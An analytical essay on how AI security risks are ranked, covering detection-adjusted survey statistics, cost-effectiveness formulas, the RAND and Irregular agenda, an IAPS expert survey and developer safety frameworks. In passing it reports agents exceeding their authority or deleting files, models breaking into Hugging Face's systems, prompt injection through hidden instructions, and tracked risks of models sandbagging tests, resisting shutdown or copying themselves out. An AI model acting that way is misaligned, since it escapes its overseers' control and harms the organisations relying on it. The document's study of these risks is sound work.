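Suppose a survey asks 200 firms whether they suffered a certain attack last year, and all of them say no. Let p be the share of firms that attackers hit and d the chance that a firm notices and reports it. If the firms are a random sample, the chance of 200 negative answers is

(1 − d × p)²⁰⁰

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Any higher value would make such a clean result very unlikely. Solving for p gives

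p = (1 − 0.05^(1/200)) / d ≈ 1.5% / d

| Chance that a firm notices and reports the attack | Upper bound on the share of firms attacked |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.5% |
| 50% | 3% |
| 10% | 15% |
| 5% | 30% |
| 1% | No limit |

If firms notice every attack, the survey shows that attackers hit at most about 1.5% of firms. If firms notice only one attack in ten, the share could be as high as 15%, and a survey would need about 2,000 firms to lower that limit to 1.5%. If they notice only one in a hundred, the survey's result would not be surprising even if attackers had hit every firm.

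Grosse and colleagues tried to measure d in their 2023 survey by asking practitioners how likely they were to notice an attack, on a scale from 1 to 100. The average was 50, with a quarter of the answers below about 25 and a quarter above about 75. Random answers would produce roughly the same result, and the researchers couldn't use the data. Practitioners may not know how likely they are to notice an attack.

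The chance of detection also differs greatly between attacks, so a list ranked by recorded cases can be in the wrong order. Criminals who use ransomware reveal the attack because they want to be paid. A membership inference attack consists of ordinary-looking queries, and a successful adversarial example looks like any other mistake by the model. Suppose a group of hospitals records 20 cases of agents exceeding their authority and one poisoned model. If staff notice 80% of the cases involving agents but only 2% of poisonings, the best estimates are 25 cases involving agents and 50 poisonings. The poisoning estimate would be extremely rough because it rests on a single case.

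Low counts can also reflect successful defence, which is how OWASP explains the scarcity of prompt injection in its data. Attackers also may not need the harder methods yet. If a default password opens a hospital's network, they don't have to poison the model that reads its X-rays, but that could change once the hospital fixes its passwords.

### Should scarce evidence lower a risk's rank?

There is a good case for ranking a threat lower when few attacks have been reported. Otherwise, someone could justify worrying about any threat, however fanciful, by saying that its victims haven't noticed. Adversarial examples have been public for more than a decade, and if criminals had been making much money from them, some victim would probably have traced a large loss to one. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that attackers choose the cheapest method that works and that defenders should give priority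 to the most likely threats. Defences also have drawbacks, such as the accuracy that a model loses in adversarial training.

Even a poor detector provides some evidence when it finds nothing. Suppose a security officer thinks it equally likely that an attack is common, hitting 5% of firms a year, or rare, hitting 0.1%. Then 200 firms report no cases. If firms notice one attack in ten, the chance of that result is 37% if the attack is common (0.995²⁰⁰) and 98% if it is rare (0.9999²⁰⁰). The officer's belief that the attack is common should fall from 50% to

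0.37 / (0.37 + 0.98) ≈ 27%

With perfect detection it would fall to about 0.004%. A lack of known incidents should therefore lower a risk's rank, but by less when incidents are hard to notice. Data leaks through open databases and agents that delete files are fairly visible, so their counts deserve considerable weight. A low count for poisoning should carry less weight, because hospitals might be slow to notice it and might then blame something else.

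Past counts are also weak evidence about attacks that have only recently become possible or profitable. The incident records cover ten years without adversarial examples, but agents with access to email and payments have been common for much less time. Finding only two cases of harmful prompt injection is therefore less reassuring than finding no adversarial examples.

A company can reduce some of this uncertainty by attacking its own systems. Kumar and colleagues recommended red teaming, in which an independent team tries to break into a system, partly to judge how likely an attack is. Red teaming can measure how often staff notice an attack, though it can't show how many criminals will try one. If a hospital's testers sent its agent 20 letters with harmless hidden instructions and staff noticed four, the estimated detection rate would be around 20%, with a plausible range of 6% to 44%.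 A year without a reported injection would then be modest evidence that few had occurred, and the hospital would know it needed better logs.

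## How is it decided what to work on first?

MIT's panel ranked risks by likelihood and severity, but an organization that worked through such a list in order could waste much of its budget. There may be no known way to reduce the most serious risk, or someone else may already be working on it. People who set priorities therefore also consider tractability, which is how much progress a given amount of money and time would produce. Two groups of researchers have asked experts to judge the tractability of AI security problems, and companies that develop leading models have their own criteria for deciding which dangers to track.

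### Why the gravest risk may have to wait

Suppose a hospital expects to lose an average of $5 million a year to poisoned diagnostic models and $400,000 a year to staff who paste patient notes into chatbots. It can compare what two projects would achieve in their first year:

loss prevented per dollar = expected loss × share prevented ÷ cost

| Project | Expected yearly loss | Share prevented | Cost | Loss prevented per dollar |
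|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test diagnostic models for backdoors | $5,000,000 | 2% | $500,000 | $0.20 |
| Give staff a secure chatbot | $400,000 | 50% | $50,000 | $4.00 |

Poisoning is the larger risk, but the chatbot project does 20 times as much good per dollar. These figures are invented, but they show how a technical advance can change priorities. If a new test prevented half of the losses from poisoning at the same cost, the poisoning project would prevent $5 of losses per dollar spent and rank first, even though neither risk had changed.

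Some defences also take a lot of computing power to run. OpenAI extended its monitoring of models in training and testing after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

How neglected a problem is matters because extra effort usually achieves more where few people are working. For example, if the supplier of a hospital's diagnostic model already tests it thoroughly, the hospital's own tests will catch only what the supplier missed.

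Some defences take so long to build that work has to start well before the threat arrives. Suppose the hospital expects attackers to start exploiting its old scanners in five years, and replacing them takes four. It also expects a new kind of fraud in two years, but can train staff to recognise it in three months. For each project,

latest start = expected arrival of the threat − time needed to build the defence

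The hospital can wait one year before replacing the scanners and 21 months before training staff, so it should address the more distant threat first. If it is unsure when the threats will arrive, it should start even earlier.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* applies similar reasoning to cyberattacks. It describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which defenders can use advanced AI to find and fix weaknesses before the same abilities become widely available. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models are six to seven months behind closed models in cybersecurity, which gives a rough idea of the window's length. A hospital that needs a year to replace vulnerable software would miss the window even if it started on the day a new closed model came out.

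Reversibility can also help rank two risks that look equally bad. Suppose two leaks each cost the hospital $50,000 a month. One comes from an open database that staff close after two months, so it costs $100,000 in total. The other comes from a published model that memorised patient records. Nobody can recall the copies, so the losses reach $6 million over ten years. Reversible defences also have an advantage, because a hospital can try one before it is sure of the threat and drop it if it causes trouble.

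### The RAND and Irregular agenda

In July 2026 Gekker and colleagues, most of them at RAND or the security company Irregular, published an agenda ranking projects that could improve AI security. MIT's panel had ranked the dangers themselves.

More than 20 experts took part. The researchers first interviewed five people from government, industry and nonprofits, and listed 60 possible projects. They then held a workshop where 14 experts (seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society) suggested more. After the researchers merged duplicates, the participants rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven additional experts estimated how much effort each project would take, counting coordination and difficulty as well as money. Two researchers searched public sources for existing work on each project, leaving out student projects and other efforts too small to make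 much difference.

The researchers converted the importance ratings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 before averaging them. They did this to reflect the wording of the scoring guide, so a project rated 5 counts as ten times as important as one rated 4. They then calculated

cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The last term accounts for neglect. A new project with no competitors gets full credit for its importance, while one that joins nine others gets a tenth of the credit. The researchers assumed that all ten contribute equally because they had no information on which were more capable.

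They took the highest-scoring projects on each measure, merged three that dealt with sharing information, and arrived at 18 priority areas in four themes. The table gives each area's two scores, with its place in the published top tens in brackets.

| Theme | Priority area | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy and policy | National strategy to deter theft or sabotage of AI by other states | 46.89 (1) | 0.18 |
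| | Technical security standards | 32.50 | 0.54 (7) |
| | Analysis linking AI abilities to effects on society | 13.18 | 0.53 (8) |
| | Shared vocabulary | 15.20 | 0.51 (9) |
| | Public hub of guidance and tools | 8.75 | 2.29 (1) |
| Public-private coordination | Sharing of threat intelligence and incident reports | 46.75 (2) | 0.59 (6) |
| | Joint public and private investment | 38.50 (6) | 0.17 |
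| | Government background checks for sensitive staff | 24.20 | 0.48 (10) |
| | Plans for responding to incidents | 11.50 | 1.00 (3) |
| Technical security | Confidential computing | 42.73 (4) | 0.02 |
| | AI that writes more secure code | 41.00 (5) | 0.12 |
| | Protocols for auditing AI companies and systems | 36.83 (7) | 1.74 |
| | Tamper-proof hardware for model weights | 35.54 (8) | 0.03 |
| | Specifications for top-tier red teaming | 18.00 | 1.27 (2) |
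| Agents | Permission frameworks | 46.00 (3) | 0.03 |
| | Mathematical proof that a system cannot take certain dangerous actions | 35.20 (9) | 0.03 |
| | Risk management framework | 33.14 (10) | 0.84 (4) |
| | Threat models for AI that attacks the computers it runs on | 29.13 | 0.65 (5) |

The two scores for information sharing come from different projects within the merged area. Auditing protocols had the second-highest cost-effectiveness score, but the published top ten for cost-effectiveness leaves them out because they were already on the importance list. A funder who read only that list would miss one of the few projects that scored very well on both measures.

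### Why the two lists differ

Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* says that the most cost-effective projects are foundations the field lacks, such as shared guidance and plans for handling incidents. The most important projects tend to need government action or difficult technical research. For example, a small nonprofit could set up a hub for guidance, but it couldn't promise sanctions against a state that stole model weights.

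Confidential computing shows why an important project can score so badly on cost-effectiveness. It protects a model's weights while the model is running by keeping them encrypted until they reach an isolated area of the chip that the rest of the machine can't read. The hardware can also prove to an outsider that this area is running only approved software.

Chip makers and cloud companies already sell the basic technology for confidential computing. Using it for a large model is harder, because developers have to protect weights spread over many chips, manage the encryption keys and investigate faults without seeing inside the protected area. Microsoft and OpenAI are working on this together, as are Amazon and Anthropic. Confidential computing therefore scores lower, both because it is difficult and because work is already under way.

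Dividing importance by cost-effectiveness gives the penalty, which is effort multiplied by existing efforts plus one. The penalty is about 3.8 for the hub and about 2,100 for confidential computing, though the second figure could be anywhere from 1,700 to 2,850 because the published score is rounded. Confidential computing scores almost five times as high as the hub on importance, but its penalty is several hundred times as large.

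The formula suits someone with a little money and a free choice of projects. It is less suitable for a government or a large developer, which may have to complete an expensive project because nobody else can. It also assumes that a tenth project in a crowded area adds a tenth of the value, but if the first nine fail, the tenth could provide most of it. Spending half the necessary money on tamper-proof hardware may provide no protection.

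### How firm are the agenda's rankings?

One person's rating can change the order considerably. If all 14 workshop participants rated a project and one of them switched from 4 to 5, the project's average would rise by 90 ÷ 14, or about 6.4 points, enough to move secure code from fifth to first in importance. The change would be larger if some participants left the project blank, which the researchers allowed.

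The hub's first place in cost-effectiveness is just as fragile. At least one participant must have given it a 5, because its ratings are so widely spread. If that person had given it a 4, its importance score would have dropped from 8.75 to 2.3 at most, and its cost-effectiveness from 2.29 to about 0.6. Five other projects would then have scored higher, including the omitted auditing protocols.

One person's switch couldn't close the gap between the hub's 2.29 and confidential computing's 0.02, so the broad division between cheap foundations and expensive protection is more reliable than the order of individual projects. The experts also agreed more about some projects than others. The standard deviation of their original ratings, which measures how far apart the ratings were, averaged 0.89 across all 68 projects. It was 0.52 for confidential computing, the fourth most important project,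 and 1.12 for a national deterrence strategy, the most important.

### The survey of research areas

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, had run a broader survey between December 2024 and March 2025. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) covers 105 areas of technical research, from cybersecurity to the theory of deep learning. Of the 515 researchers invited, 53 rated at least one area.

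Respondents rated their agreement with two statements about each area from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The first, on importance, was that solving the area's main problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. The second, on tractability, was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The researchers multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25.

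| Research area | Importance (ratings) | Tractability (ratings) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities appear as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Monitoring agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
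| Testing for cyberattack abilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

Respondents generally preferred practical testing and monitoring to theory. Six of the ten areas ranked most promising were about testing for dangerous abilities. The incidents involving agents in 2026 give some reason to think respondents chose well.

The exact order deserves little confidence because 53 people produced only 546 assessments, about five per area. O'Brien and colleagues left 29 areas out of the ranking because they had too few ratings. Forecasting new abilities came first with importance ratings from just three people, all of whom gave it 5. If one of them had given it 3, its promise would have been

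(5 + 5 + 3) ÷ 3 × 4.25 ≈ 18.4

If one person had rated the importance of forecasting two points lower, its score would have fallen by 2.8. That would have put it sixth, below the other four areas in the table and research on hidden abilities, which scored 18.59. The same change would have lowered agent monitoring's score by only 0.9, because that area had nine importance ratings.

The leading area, forecasting new abilities, may also have a drawback that its score doesn't reflect. One respondent worried that this research would help developers build more capable models, which could cancel out the safety benefit.

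### Important research that $10 million may not buy

The survey's summary counts eight areas that respondents considered important but not tractable with $10 million over two years. The detailed results list nine with large gaps between the two ratings:

| Research area | Importance | Tractability |
|---|---|---|
| Access control and secure interfaces | 4.75 | 2.75 |
| Secure supply chains and development | 4.57 | 3.00 |
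| Understanding how language models reason, and the limits of that reasoning | 5.00 | 3.50 |
| Preventing models from copying themselves out | 4.00 | 2.75 |
| Protecting weights and encryption keys | 4.50 | 3.25 |
| Confidential computing and isolation | 4.57 | 3.43 |
| Detecting altered models or poisoned data | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| Getting models to reveal what they know | 4.25 | 3.25 |
| Training stronger models with help from weaker ones | 4.00 | 3.22 |

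"Not tractable" is too strong for some of these results. A rating of 3 is neutral, so the 3.43 for confidential computing means respondents leaned slightly towards thinking $10 million would help. The survey also didn't cover what $100 million over five years would achieve. O'Brien and colleagues recommend smaller grants for testing and monitoring, and larger programmes lasting two to five years for supply chains and confidential computing.

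This survey and the RAND and Irregular agenda agree that weight protection and confidential computing are important and hard. Because they used different questions and mostly different people, their agreement is more convincing than either ranking alone. Their scoring systems can still rank projects differently. IAPS's method gives 15 to an area rated 5 for importance and 3 for tractability, and 16 to an area rated 4 for each. If a 5 were worth ten times as much as a 4, as Gekker and colleagues assume, the more important area would rank much higher. The choice depends on how much more harm a top-rated project would prevent, which neither panel estimated directly.

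### How developers choose which risks to track

Developers of leading models have to decide which abilities to test for before a release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives the closest attention to abilities that create a risk meeting five criteria:

- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a way in which the ability would lead to severe harm.
- Measurable: tests can track how close a model is to enabling that harm.
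- Severe: the harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- Net new: nobody could have caused the same harm, at that scale or cost, with the tools available in 2021. This is a form of marginal risk.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm immediately, or nobody would have a feasible way to prevent it once events were under way.

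Three areas passed: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. Most of a hospital security officer's concerns would not pass. A leak of patient records could devastate the hospital and still fall far below OpenAI's threshold for severity, and losses from AI-assisted fraud build up gradually. The threshold is also much higher than the one in the IAPS survey, so a cyberattack that cost $50 billion but killed nobody would count as severe in the survey but not in the framework.

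OpenAI sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each tracked area. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing danger, and Critical if it creates a new kind of danger. In cybersecurity, for example, a model is High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, and Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI requires safeguards before a High model is released and while a Critical model is still in development.

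The framework has a second list for dangers that OpenAI studies but can't yet measure well enough, or that could weaken its other safeguards. The list includes models that deliberately do badly on tests, resist shutdown or copy themselves. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to this list in 2025, partly because researchers can't fully study nuclear weapons without classified information. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and now handles it through other policies.

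According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* defined levels of AI ability and the protection each would require, and committed the company to pause if it couldn't provide that protection in time. Anthropic rewrote the policy substantially in February 2026. Version 3.4 (2026), in force since 8 July, has sections on recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, and risk reports with external review.

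OpenAI's 2025 framework appears to be its latest published version, but it is now outdated. The company wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. On 7 August 2026, it determined that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached that level in cybersecurity. Later that month it was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that the model was Critical.

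The old framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards. A critique of the 2025 version, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had noted that those safeguards were missing. In August OpenAI drew up stricter security rules, let some of its Astra work continue under them and paused much of the rest. The company responded to the threshold, but it wrote many of the detailed rules only once it had a model that needed them.

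### Do experts favour their own fields?

O'Brien and colleagues recruited mainly by inviting people whose papers they had cited as examples of the 105 areas. They also encouraged respondents to rate only the areas they knew. Many respondents were therefore probably judging whether their own field deserved another $10 million. The survey was anonymous, so the team couldn't check how much this affected the results.

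If everyone overrated their own field by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same. Some respondents also gave answers that wouldn't help them get a grant. Those who rated access control thought it was very important but gave it only 2.75 for tractability, meaning they doubted that $10 million would achieve much. This suggests that self-interest didn't determine the answers, although researchers in fashionable areas may still have been more optimistic than others.

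Asking only outsiders would create a different problem, because a specialist in language models may know little about secure chips. The RAND and Irregular workshop partly avoided both problems by having people from several fields rate the same list and discuss their reasons. But the workshop was small, and the organisers found participants mostly through their professional networks.

Some of its authors also have a commercial interest in the results, including those at Irregular and a co-founder of Watertight AI, which makes tools for overseeing agents. RAND had independent reviewers check whether these interests had influenced the method or the recommendations. Reviewers can catch a recommendation that the evidence doesn't support, but they can't tell how participants would have voted at a workshop with different organisers.

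### Do measurable risks crowd out the others?

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that OpenAI's framework covers only specific, named dangers that it can measure. For example, OpenAI considers nuclear risks likely to be substantially more severe than radiological ones, yet both are on the secondary list, partly because nuclear weapons are hard to study.

The IAPS survey has a similar bias, since its definition of tractability requires "measurable" progress. That favours research on testing, which produces measurements, over research whose benefits are harder to measure. And a better test for cyberattack abilities prevents attacks only if somebody acts on the result.

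OpenAI could reply that a threshold has to be measurable to be useful. If nobody can tell whether a model has crossed it, a company can always claim that the model hasn't. Putting a danger on the secondary list also commits OpenAI to developing better ways to measure it. This is a good reason to use measurable thresholds to decide when a model needs more safeguards, but a weaker reason to direct research money towards dangers that are already easy to test for, because more research may make the other dangers measurable.

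Legal requirements can renew attention to a neglected risk. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, explaining how its practices align with rules in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). The document covers loss of control and harmful manipulation, the second of which is closely related to the persuasion risks that the company had removed a year earlier from the framework it set for itself.

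### Who checks the developers' thresholds?

A developer that sets its own thresholds can place them where they won't delay a product. At OpenAI, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. OpenAI's 2025 framework also lets it relax its requirements if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and keep its own protections stronger than the competitor's. Even with those conditions, one careless company could lead another to lower its standards. Fortune (2025) reported that some safety and security experts praised the framework's clearer risk categories, while others voiced concern about the changes.

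The argument for letting developers do this is that they know their models best and can act before a law is ready. OpenAI's thresholds have also delayed its own work. It declared one of its models Critical, paused training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the stricter requirements that have slowed its releases now include safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. But these decisions followed a public incident at Hugging Face, so they are weaker evidence of what a developer would do if only its own staff knew about a problem.

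Laws in California, New York and the European Union now put some outside pressure on developers. GovAI points out that these laws build on developers' own frameworks, so they aren't fully independent of the companies. External reviewers can help by checking whether a developer has measured a model properly and followed its own rules. They would also need the authority to question where the developer set its threshold, since a company could follow a weak rule perfectly.
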